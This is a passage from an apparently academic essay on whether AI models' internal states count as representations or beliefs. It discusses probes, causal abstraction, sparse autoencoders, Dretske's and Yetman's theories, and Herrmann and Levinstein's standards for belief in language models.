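Linear probes had done badly at reading the discs' colours, and in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found a likely explanation. Linear probes work very well when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on whose it is and whose turn it is, much as the light depends on the two switches. In Shannon's sense, the activations carry information about colour and ownership equally well. But the network stores ownership in a form that is easier to use, which is a reason to say that it represents discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than as black or white. So looking at use can help determine what a state represents, as well as whether it represents anything.

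Researchers can't always tell precisely what a model's activations represent. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello models to output the whole board. The boards were often partly wrong, but tended to allow the same next moves as the real ones. Perhaps such a model tracks only as much of the board as it needs to predict legal moves. Its activations would then have a function, but describing their content as "the position of the discs" would overstate it.

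### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

Experiments such as Li's seem to give a good answer to the worry that models don't use the information found inside them. Researchers have generalised these experiments into a method called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, without further restrictions, every network passes this test.

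One of their examples is the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm could solve such problems with one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. If the giver is the second, the answer is the first name, and vice versa.

To test whether a network works like this, we find the part of its activations that corresponds to the variable. We then copy that part from when the network processes a sentence in which the first person does the giving, and put it in when the network processes the sentence about the mango. After the same swap, the algorithm would answer "Kristi". If the network's answers after such swaps usually match the algorithm's, we conclude that it is carrying out the algorithm.

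The variable probably doesn't correspond to any single number in the network. So researchers first translate the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there, and translate back. They usually restrict themselves to linear translations, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible translation is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network, given five assumptions:

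1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

In the proof, the second assumption ensures that the activations determine which sentence the network received, so a flexible enough translation can extract whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. The third ensures that some pattern of activations would always make the network give the desired answer, so we can choose a translation that produces such a pattern after every swap. But the translation then contains the algorithm, so we would have found the algorithm whatever the network was doing.

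Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they trained such translations on the Pythia models, a family of language models often used in this kind of research. Only the larger models they tested could solve the problem about the names, but the translations fitted the algorithm to the smaller ones too. They fitted it perfectly to untrained models with random weights, with 100% of swaps giving the predicted answer, even though those models don't satisfy the fifth assumption. Linear translations came close to a perfect fit only once the largest model had finished training.

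Sutter and colleagues think it may be sensible to require linear translations when there is reason to believe that a network stores the relevant information linearly, but there is strong evidence that networks store some information in other ways. If we allow more complicated translations, we have no principled way to limit how complicated they can be. Sutter and colleagues note that the same debate about probes was never settled.

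Their own results suggest a partial remedy. When they tested a translation on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, it mostly failed. Requiring a translation to work in new cases would rule out the most blatant tricks, such as memorising the answers for particular names. It probably wouldn't rule out all of them, because the translations did work on new sentences with names from the training data.

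### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers had argued about a similar result decades earlier. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose a machine goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since its surroundings keep affecting it. Call its states over three successive minutes r1, r2 and r3. If we define "A" as r1 or r3, and "B" as r2, then the rock has gone from A to B and back to A. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movements has the same structure as the program.

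Putnam's and Searle's arguments resemble the informational one, since they all seem to find something mental or computational in a rock, but they work differently. The informational argument relies on a real dependence that doesn't need an interpreter. The rock's warmth depends on the sun, and relabelling its temperatures can't make it carry information about a coin tossed in another country. The data-processing inequality guarantees this, since relabelling the temperatures is a way of processing them. The informational argument leads to too many representations because this kind of dependence is common. In Putnam's argument, what the rock computes depends entirely on the labels, so it can run a chess program as easily as a payroll program. He and Searle end up with too many computations because they let us choose the relation between the rock and the program after seeing what happened.

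Dretske and others added something to the informational relation, such as a function. Critics of Putnam, including David Chalmers, instead restricted which mappings count. They held that a mapping should also be right about what would have happened if things had gone differently. A computer running WordStar would have done something different if someone had pressed another key, but Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did.

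The theorem about networks is harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock because its translations have to give the right answer for every input and every swap between inputs. They therefore already meet a version of the demand that a mapping also hold in cases that didn't occur. The theorem also combines the two kinds of triviality. Its second assumption is that all the information about the input is present, and the unrestricted translation then does the same job as Putnam's labels. Critics of Putnam can still object that the translation is too gerrymandered to count, but they then have to explain which translations are natural. They could allow only operations that the next part of the network could perform, which would at least make the choice depend on the network and not on the researcher.

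### Meaningful features in meaningless networks

In the work described so far, researchers chose in advance which features to look for. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for finding features without making that choice. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable thing, such as references to the sea. There are too many units to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model describe what the texts that activate a unit have in common. They then test whether a language model can use the description to identify where the unit is active.

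Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. In some copies, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In another comparison, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's initial list of numbers with new random numbers every time the word occurred.

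Descriptions of units from that last, noisy version worked little better than chance. But in the larger models, descriptions of units in the random networks worked about as well as those of units in the trained ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the features its units seem to stand for.

Heap and colleagues did not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks. They noticed that units from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words. Units from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, as expected if they had picked up something more abstract. The usual scores did not reflect this difference. They also cited an earlier study of chess, in which sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggested that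 language may be special because most words are rare, so even random weights pass on a pattern in which only a few things are present at a time.

A network with random weights is the closest thing in AI to the rock in the sun. One of its units may be active whenever "dog" appears, and so carry information about the word. But on Dretske's account the unit does not represent the word, because no training has recruited it for carrying that information. Nor does the network succeed at anything that the information could help explain. If a method finds "representations" in such a network that are as good as those it finds in a trained one, it is presumably detecting information already in the text.

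The problem can be worse in larger models. Some researchers have claimed that large models trained on different data, and even on text and images, come to represent the world in the same way, because there is only one world to represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that similar patterns of activation don't determine what those patterns represent, for the reasons behind Fodor's disjunction problem. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the apparent similarities between models disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

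### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has tried to connect these methods with what philosophers mean by representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which first appeared in 2023, Harding proposed three criteria for saying that some part of a language model represents a property of its input:

1. Its activations carry information about the property.
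2. The model uses this information to perform its task.
3. The activations can misrepresent the property.

We can test each criterion. Suppose we suspect that some activations represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A probe, with suitable controls, tests the first criterion. For the second, we remove the information and see whether the model gets worse at choosing between "is" and "are". For the third, we give the model a sentence about "the keys", change the activations to what they would be for a single key, and see whether it writes "is". If it does, the model has treated a plural subject as singular, and we can explain the mistake by what the activations represented.

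These criteria exclude a lot. ELMo's activations carry the information that "dog" drew label 17, but this doesn't help ELMo do anything better. An untrained network also fails to meet them, because it doesn't perform the task. The criteria also make representation relative to a task, since a model might use certain activations to choose verbs but not to translate numbers into words.

The third criterion raises the same difficulty as the case of the bacterium and the bar magnet, where it was unclear whether the bacterium's internal magnets were in error. Editing activations is a similar sort of interference, and the edited activations count as wrong only by the standard of the task. If a researcher chooses the task, she may also have chosen what counts as an error. If training sets the task, Harding's criteria need something like the functions Dretske appealed to.

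Harding's tests also differ from Ganson's test, which left an animal unchanged and altered how well its signals matched the world. Harding's tests change the signal while the world stays the same. This shows that the signal affects the behaviour, but doesn't show by itself that the signal is there because it matches the world.

Harding's criteria would probably not satisfy William Ramsey, since a thermostat seems to meet them. Its strip carries information about temperature, the heating stops working properly without it, and an ice cube can make it register the wrong temperature. Some philosophers have therefore proposed stricter definitions. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), for example, also requires that the information support behaviour that still works when conditions change.

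## Whether AI systems' states meet the conditions for representation

Probes and interventions can show that a model carries some information and uses it. But people decided what the model is for, so one might think its states get any content they have from those people. Dretske came to think that a fuel gauge gets its content from drivers in this way. He was also skeptical about computers, though at first for a different reason.

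### What computers lack

In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), Dretske argued that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to rational agents. He didn't mean feelings, because he thought a computer's inability to feel sick is no more reason to deny that it can solve problems than a person's inability to do differential calculus is reason to deny that they can love.

Dretske found no connection between a computer's symbols and the things they stand for. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, debate whether this matters. As Hauser reads Dretske, a person's belief that dogs are animals is about dogs because the sight or sound of a dog can prompt it. A program might contain a rule that all dogs are animals, but no dog has any effect on the program's symbol for dogs, so the symbol means something only to us.

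Hauser's reply starts from his pocket calculator, which he calls Cal:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.

Therefore, Cal thinks.

Hauser rejects the objection that Cal doesn't really calculate because the numerals mean nothing to it. If meaning required direct causal links between words and what they stand for, he argues, many of the words in Helen Keller's books would have meant little or nothing to her, since she was blind and deaf. Numerals are an even harder case for Dretske, because numbers can't cause anything. He can require at most that someone who means two by "2" be able to use it in counting. A person cut off from all sights and sounds could still count her breaths, or how often she carried a one while adding in her head. If that is enough, Hauser thinks, then so is Cal's ability to count key presses and the steps of its own program.

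William Rapaport doubts that a pocket calculator can count its key presses, but he finds it more plausible that the calculator can mean numbers. Its buttons and display show numerals, states of its circuits serve as numbers, and its wiring links the two. Rapaport therefore accepts that the calculator thinks in the weak sense of having one mental ability. He denies that it thinks in a stronger sense, because it doesn't understand what adding is and can't give itself a sum to do.

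This is a good reply to the demand for causal links, but Dretske's later demand for functions is harder to meet. Suppose a worn circuit makes Cal display 12 when someone enters 2 + 9. This counts as a mistake because engineers built Cal to add. Cal has never learned anything and its errors do it no harm, so nothing in its own history makes 11 the right answer. On Dretske's 1988 theory, Cal's states can represent numbers only because people gave them that function, as they did with a fuel gauge.

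### What training adds

Nobody connects an image classifier's units to the word "panda" the way an engineer connects a thermostat's strip to the boiler. Engineers set up a training process, and the process makes the connections. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a classifier can therefore meet Dretske's conditions for learned behaviour:

1. Internal states of some type correlate with a feature of the environment.
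2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with the feature.

His example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorted images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, AlexNet gave every category a probability. An algorithm called gradient descent then compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted each connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

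We can see why the third condition holds by following one connection in a simple case. Suppose that a network has to decide whether photographs show pandas. For each photograph, gradient descent changes the connection between a unit and the "panda" output by

step size × (correct answer − network's probability) × unit's activity

where the correct answer is 1 for a panda and 0 otherwise. Suppose that there are 100 photographs of pandas and 100 of other things, and that the network starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. Unit A is active (with activity 1) for 90 of the pandas and 10 of the other photographs. The pandas strengthen its connection by 90 × 0.5 = 45 steps and the others weaken it by 10 × 0.5 = 5, so it grows by 40 steps. Unit B is active for 50 photographs of each kind. Its connection gains 25 steps and loses 25, so it doesn't change.

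Unit A therefore comes to produce the answer "panda" because its activity correlates with pandas. This is very similar to what happened to the rat in the Skinner box.

There are some differences. A rat has to try pressing the bar before food can strengthen any connection, and natural selection needs variants that already exist. Gradient descent doesn't try anything out, because it calculates which changes would help. It also changes what the units respond to, whereas the rat's eyes and brain already responded to the light. But Dretske required only that a state control an output because of what it indicates, and this seems to be true of unit A at every step. (Unit A is right only 90% of the time, so it doesn't indicate pandas in his strict sense, but we saw the same problem with the rat.)

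Training gives functions only to information that helped reduce the model's prediction error. A language model's activations might carry information about an author's nationality. If that information never helped the model predict words, then on Dretske's theory the model doesn't represent nationality, even if a probe can accurately detect it in the activations.

Dretske offered his conditions as an account of action. Butlin regards AlexNet as a problem for that account because it meets the conditions but isn't an agent and has no goals. Butlin thinks agents must also produce outputs because of what those outputs lead to later. Systems can learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which they receive rewards instead of correct answers and what they do affects what they encounter next.

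Suppose that a program is learning a game in which it must pick up a key, which earns nothing, and then open a door, which earns 10 points. A method called Q-learning estimates the value of each action and corrects the estimate by

reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

where γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at zero, and let each correction apply in full. The first time through, picking up the key still has a value of zero, but opening the door now has a value of 10. The second time, the correction for picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The program will now tend to pick up the key because of what this leads to.

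A defender of Dretske's account can accept all this. AlexNet might represent pandas without having any desires about them. Language models usually get both kinds of training. Developers first train them to predict text, which resembles AlexNet's training because each prediction has a correct answer, and then often add reinforcement learning.

### Whether the functions are still borrowed

Dretske might not have agreed. Butlin notes that Dretske in 1993 called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in neural networks in 1988. Dretske's argument fits calculators well enough, but a trained network is a product of both engineering and learning.

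In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, Coelho Mollo thinks that the functions of any future artificial cognitive systems will almost certainly depend on minds. The dependence might be direct, through what designers and users want, or indirect, through artificial processes that people set up.

AlexNet's functions depend on people indirectly, because engineers chose the images, the labels and the measure of error. Similarly, a psychologist chose when the rat would get food, and farmers chose which sheepdogs to breed. Yet nobody concludes that a sheepdog sees sheep only in a sense derived from its breeders' purposes. Choosing what a process rewards is different from giving a particular state its function, and AlexNet's engineers didn't need to know which units would respond to pandas, or even that any would.

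Food benefits the rat no matter who supplies it, but AlexNet doesn't benefit from a low error rate. Someone who thinks that natural functions come from an organism's needs, as Dretske suggested in 1986, can therefore say that AlexNet's states have functions only for us. That position is reasonable, but it makes needs rather than learning the source of content, so a network like AlexNet would lack content of its own however it had learned.

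### Copied weights

A developer usually trains a language model once, saves its weights in a file, and loads the file onto many other machines. The copies work just as the original did, but the machines that run them may not have been used in training.

This need not be a problem for someone who thinks functions pass from ancestors to descendants, since a copy could inherit its functions as a bird's wing does. It is more of a problem for Dretske, because a copied model seems to be like the moth, which got its wiring from its ancestors and not from its own learning. If so, what the model's states represent could explain its behaviour only on the machines that trained it.

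That is hard to believe. Dretske could answer that the individual that learned is the set of weights, which can run in many places. But Butlin says his claims about artificial agents concern particular implementations of algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. Anyone who takes this view and also thinks representation requires learning has to explain how one implementation can inherit another's learning history.

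Suppose an engineer types in the weights by hand. If she reads them from a printout, she is just copying them. If she worked out for herself which weights would detect pandas, she has given the network's states their functions, as she might with a thermostat. If she typed random numbers that happened to match the trained weights, which is extremely unlikely, the network is like Swampman and its states have no functions.

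On a historical theory, networks with identical weights could have learned content, borrowed content or no content. Probes and interventions would give the same results for all of them, so researchers who accept such a theory also need to know where the weights came from.

Landau and Keren think Shea's theory suits AI better, because under it even Swampman's states can acquire content once he starts learning from feedback. A network with fixed weights can't learn this way, but perhaps its users could stabilise its function instead, by keeping it running because it is good at spotting pandas.

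### Yetman's conditions

Yetman doesn't require any particular history. On this account, a system's internal state represents a feature if

1. the state carries information about the feature,
2. the system can exploit this information,
3. exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature, and
4. the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

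Carrying information here means sharing any amount of mutual information. Yetman explains the other conditions using a map of Toronto. You can exploit the map's information if you can use the map to find your way, but not if you can only use it to mop up milk. Your behaviour is robust if you could still find your way after small changes, such as a different starting point.

Shea tied representation to success, but Yetman does not. If you always held a map upside down, it would reliably get you lost, but it would still be a map. For a similar reason, Yetman doesn't require that a state be able to misrepresent. If you never left the highways, a map that got only the highways right would serve you as well as a perfect one.

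The fourth condition is supposed to prevent almost everything from being a representation. The map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory where it was printed. According to Yetman, it doesn't represent the ink because it plays no part in any ink-related behaviour of yours. But the third condition already seems to exclude the ink, because you don't do anything related to it.

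If melting frost counts as sun-related behaviour, the rock seems to meet all four conditions. Its warmth carries information about the sun and causes the frost on top to melt, on both still and windy days. The rock even passes an intervention test, because if we warm it with a fire, the frost melts just as if the sun had shone.

Yetman could say that the rock doesn't *exploit* its warmth, but whether that is true depends on what counts as behaviour. On this account, a system exploits a state's information when its behaviour can depend on the state in a way relevant to the state's content. The obvious answer is that behaviour, unlike melting frost, can succeed or fail, but it isn't clear that Yetman can give this answer after separating representation from success.

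The thermostat passes more easily, since its strip carries information about the room's temperature and operates the switch. Its behaviour is also robust, because it keeps the room comfortable when someone opens a window or many guests arrive. Yetman doesn't discuss thermostats but does contrast representation with feedback loops that continuously control some variable. A thermostat is about the simplest such loop, so Yetman seems unlikely to want it to pass.

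Yetman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so even if the rock failed one of them, it wouldn't follow that the rock doesn't represent anything. To exclude rocks, Yetman would have to claim that at least one of the conditions is necessary.

### Models as look-up tables

The conditions are more useful for Yetman's main purpose, arguing against the view that language models are just enormous look-up tables. A look-up table pairs each input with an output, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. If models worked like this, they should fail on inputs unlike those in their training.

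Yetman cites two experiments in which models generalised beyond the examples they had seen. Kenneth Li and colleagues retrained their Othello model without a quarter of the game tree. Tested on the full range of games, it made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it about colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole set of colours, so that each code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model could hardly have memorised these pairings, but it did just as well, at 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, its score fell to 13%.

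One could reply that a model is a *fuzzy* look-up table, which treats a new input like the most similar ones it has stored. A translator of this kind might give the French for "kitten" when the input is "kitty", even though "kitty" isn't in its table, because the two words share several pairs of letters. Yetman answers that the stored patterns would themselves be representations of features of the input. This seems hasty, because sorting new cases into old groups can produce robust behaviour with little internal processing. A thermostat, for example, is in effect a look-up table with two entries, cold and warm, and every room is similar enough to one of them.

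Yetman accepts that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has representations. A driver collecting her children by a new route might be following a map in her head or just turning right at every opportunity. So Yetman also relies on interventions, such as the edits to the Othello model's board. In 2024 researchers working on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet found a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised it to ten times its original level, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks such patterns appear to meet all four conditions. They probably do, but a thermostat's strip does too, so anyone who claims that the model represents in a richer sense needs a further condition.

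### Whether the theories assume what they explain

The accounts so far assume that a system without representations can come to have them, for instance through training. Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that the leading theories can't explain how this happens.

Wu distinguishes carrying information from statistical encoding and from representation. A state is a statistical encoding if it compresses regularities in some data, as a language model's activations do. A state is a representation, in Wu's sense, if it stands for something, the system uses it in ways sensitive to what it stands for, and it can be wrong by the system's own standards. Training clearly produces statistical encodings, but the question is whether it also produces representations.

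According to Wu, each theory's answer describes a system that already represents. Theories based on natural selection, for example, start with mechanisms whose states guide what an organism does. Selection doesn't presuppose any representation, but Wu thinks that an organism already organised to use its states as guides has made the transition we wanted to explain. If we then ask how it came to be organised this way, the answer again describes a system that already represents, which leads to a regress. Wu compares this to explaining the first thing that copied itself by appealing to genetic replication.

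Wu finds the same problem in Dretske's learning period, because learning to respond to an indicator presupposes the causal and functional organisation needed to respond. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker made a similar complaint earlier, charging that Dretske's theory is circular, and Richardson (1996) defends Dretske against her in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*.

The objection doesn't seem to apply to the rat, because we can describe every step of its training without saying that anything represents anything. The same is true of a network that starts with random weights and changes them by arithmetic. Wu can reply that this explains how the connections changed, but not why the result counts as a representation. That is a fair question, close to Hutto and Myin's question about how anything could turn covariation into content, but it doesn't show that Dretske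 assumed content at the start.

The comparison with copying may also help Dretske. Self-copying might have developed gradually from molecules that copied themselves very badly, with no clear point at which it began. If representation also comes in degrees, there may have been no first representation to explain.

Wu also suggests a way to tell whether language models have made the transition. A system with real representations should do well even when the statistics of its training text are a poor guide to content. Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models struggled with logical problems when the wording changed or the content went against common sense. But people also reason worse when a valid conclusion sounds false, and the models in those studies are now several generations old. Wu doesn't claim to have shown that language models lack representations.

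### Words or the world

Yetman leaves open whether a language model's states, if they represent anything, are about Paris or only about the word "Paris" and the words that tend to appear near it.

Training gives one reason to think that a language model's states represent words rather than the things words describe. A model trained only to predict text never encounters Paris, and its training rewards only correct predictions of the next word. If training gives the model's states their functions, those functions seem to concern words. If everyone began to write that Lyon was the capital of France while the government stayed in Paris, further training would favour states that matched the texts rather than the government's location.

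The bacterium with the magnets raised a similar problem, and Coelho Mollo notes that theories based on functions disagree about such bacteria. Millikan's approach favoured the distant condition, oxygen, as what the signal represents, because oxygen matters to the system that uses the signal. But a model that only predicts text does its job if it gets the words right, regardless of the facts about France, so even her approach seems to favour the view that the model's states represent words.

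In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which first appeared in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued that training a model with human feedback after it has learned from texts can connect its states with the world. In this kind of training, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer. If people prefer true answers, the training favours states that match the world and not only the texts. They also argued that giving a model a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection.

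People reward answers they believe to be true, so a model's states may have the function of tracking what people will approve of rather than what is true. The argument that training gives these states content about the world is stronger when success doesn't depend on opinion, as when developers reward a model for writing code that passes tests. Even then, the argument supports only content about how programs behave.

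Those who think a language model's states represent the world can also point out that people learn a great deal from words alone. Most of us know about Napoleon only from what others have said or written, and our beliefs are still about him. Hauser made a similar point about people blind from birth, who can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. But Rapaport noted that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, still had touch. A model trained only on text has no contact with the world except through words, and it isn't clear whether words can refer to things for such a system.

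The experiment with colours doesn't settle this. The model seems to have picked up how colours are related, which suggests that it represents colours. But people's use of colour words has much the same structure, so the model might represent that instead. The Othello model tracks the board and not just the list of moves. That may not make it a clearer case, because the moves and the rules determine an Othello position, while what is true of Paris doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it.

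The similarities between large models do not settle whether their states represent anything, either. Some researchers have attributed these similarities to the models' sharing one world, an idea that Minyoung Huh and colleagues called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. Huh and colleagues asked whether different models treat the same inputs as similar. For instance, a model of text and a model of images might both place dogs close to wolves and far from teapots.

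Such a match doesn't show what either model represents. Landau and Keren argue that to establish this, researchers would also have to identify the relevant state, show how it contributes to success or failure at some task, and trace its causal role in the model. They think research on models' internal workings can help. It could show that a later part of a model relies on some state when the model answers questions about Paris. But whether that makes the state about the city will still depend on what we count as success.

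### Verdicts on six cases

The table applies these views to six cases. An asterisk marks a verdict the theorist states, and the others are inferences from the theories. Bare information is the view that carrying information is enough for representing. Rupert's column concerns only mental representation, since his theory leaves open whether other things represent in some other sense. Yetman's column shows only which cases meet the conditions in that theory, which are sufficient for representation but not necessary.

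| | Bare information | Dretske (1988) | Ramsey | Rupert | Shea | Yetman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-warmed rock | Yes | No | No | No | No | Only if any effect counts as behaviour |
| Tree rings | Yes | No | No | No | No | Only if any effect counts as behaviour |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, with a borrowed function* | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Magnetotactic bacterium | Yes | Yes, but its content is unclear | No | Presumably not | Probably | Yes |
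| Untrained network | Yes | No | No | No | No | Only if any effect counts as behaviour |
| Trained language model | Yes | Yes, where training recruited a state for what it indicates | Only where it uses an internal model of something | Probably | Probably | Yes, in some cases* |

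## From representations to beliefs in language models

Most of these theories allow that a trained language model has states that represent something, but it doesn't follow that the model believes anything. English speakers say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus", so something in their heads presumably keeps track of the order of size and colour words. Many have never thought about this order and couldn't describe it. If a teacher told them that colour comes first, some might believe her and still say "a big red bus". A state can therefore represent something and guide what a person does without being a belief.

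The state that orders a speaker's adjectives has one use and almost none of the other features of an ordinary belief. Someone who believes that the last bus leaves at eleven takes this to be true. If she merely supposed for the sake of argument that it left at midnight, or wished that it did, she would represent a midnight bus without believing in one. She can use her belief for many purposes, such as planning her evening, answering a stranger's question or spotting a misprint in a timetable. She can also draw conclusions from it. If she finds out that her watch is ten minutes slow, she works out that she has less time than she thought. If she sees a bus leave at half past eleven, she will probably give the belief up, because it conflicts with what she saw. And since she wants to get home, the belief makes her leave the party in time.

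Solving the triviality problem for representation would not settle whether language models have beliefs. Suppose philosophers agreed on a condition that excluded rocks and thermostats but admitted the state a language model uses to track whether a sentence's subject is plural. We would know that the model represents the subject as plural, but the state might only help it choose between "is" and "are". Yetman argues that language models have representations but takes no position on whether any of them are beliefs. Dretske's orders of intentionality don't settle the question either, because they rank contents by how finely they distinguish conditions that go together, and a supposition can be as fine-grained as a belief.

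### Standards for belief in a model

To learn which of two events someone thinks is more likely, an economist can offer her a dollar if the event she picks occurs. This doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and might not care about money if it could. But researchers can read and edit everything that happens inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs there, by finding a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and showing that the model uses these tags to work out what to write.

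Some critics think looking for beliefs in language models is hopeless because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Natural selection favoured people for leaving descendants rather than for believing truths, but we still track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict words.

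Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. One of them, accuracy, requires the tags to be mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If a model's beliefs help explain why it performs so well, many of them must be true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out what a speaker of an unknown language believes. We would start by assuming she is right about whether it is raining, and leave her views on monetary policy until later.

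Coherence concerns how the tags fit together. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.05. It should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same probability. The tags also have to cover combinations of sentences. If the model also gives "Proust was a French author" 0.9, its probability for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should lie between 0.85 and 0.9.

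A model meets the standard of uniformity if the same method of reading the tags works on every subject, whether the sentences are about cities or about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the standard is partly for our convenience. A model that tracked the truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't use what they had learned about one subject to find out what the model believed about another.

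The last standard, use, requires the tags to affect what the model writes in the way that beliefs would. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. We then edit its activations so that it tags "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was using the tag. Use is hard to test in general, because what someone does with a belief depends on what else she believes and wants. For example, an honest adviser and a swindler both benefit from having true beliefs but use them differently.

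A thermostat meets only some of these standards. Its strip usually indicates correctly whether the room is cold, and the strip's position controls the boiler. Its states don't contradict one another, but only because it has so few. It has no state for "the room is cold and it is raining", so it fails the part of coherence that concerns combinations. It also fails uniformity in any interesting sense, since we can't use a method for reading its strip to read representations of any other subject. Its use of the strip is also limited, because it has no other information to combine with the strip's position. Someone can therefore hold that the strip represents the temperature and still reject McCarthy's view that thermostats have beliefs.

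Herrmann and Levinstein's standards describe what would make it useful to ascribe beliefs to a language model, given what we want to know about such models and how we can study them. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim to define belief for every creature, so a dog might fail their standards too and still have beliefs. A dog that hears a key in the lock may well believe that its owner is home, although it probably can't represent that its owner is home and Proust was a French author.

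### Early probes for truth

By then, several researchers had reported signs of truth inside models. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes were very accurate, but Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". On one set of common facts, adding negated sentences reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. That is roughly chance, and it happened even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences.

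The probes had apparently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original statements, perhaps whether the words in a sentence often occur together. That is as true of "Paris is not the capital of France" as of "Paris is the capital of France". Adding negations removes only this one correlation. Researchers need statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and these also tend to be statements that most people in the West believe or that anyone can check online, so a probe might be detecting either of those properties instead.

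In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes for coherence rather than accuracy. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Researchers can therefore train a probe to give opposite answers to the two claims without labelling either one as true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also gave unreliable results when they rephrased sentences with negations. They argued that this happened because many properties besides truth are coherent. For example, a probe might detect what is true in an imaginary world where Paris is in Italy. It would classify "Paris is in Italy" as true and "Paris is not in Italy" as false, so its answers would be perfectly coherent but often wrong about the real world.

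In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used a more logically varied set of statements to look for a direction in a model's activation space that separated true statements from false ones. They also tested whether the model used this direction, by asking it whether a statement was true or false while shifting its activations from the true side to the false side or the other way. If such shifts systematically make the model's answers worse, the model was using that direction to answer.

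However, the direction sometimes differed even between closely related statements, such as positive and negative statements about cities. One explanation Marks and Tegmark considered was that models represent truth separately for different types of statement. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. The test also covers only one task. A person who believed that Paris was in France would rely on that belief when booking a train, as well as when asked whether it was true.

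The models in these studies are now several generations old, and even for those models, the probes' failures didn't show that there was no truth signal. The signal could have been spread over several layers, for instance. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers when the sentences were logically more complex. We would expect this if a model first assesses "A" and "B" and only then "A and B".

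### Stable dispositions to act

A model could tag every sentence correctly and still behave so erratically that we couldn't say what it was trying to do. To determine whether ChatGPT has a mind, by which they mean beliefs, desires and intentions, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask both whether it represents the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

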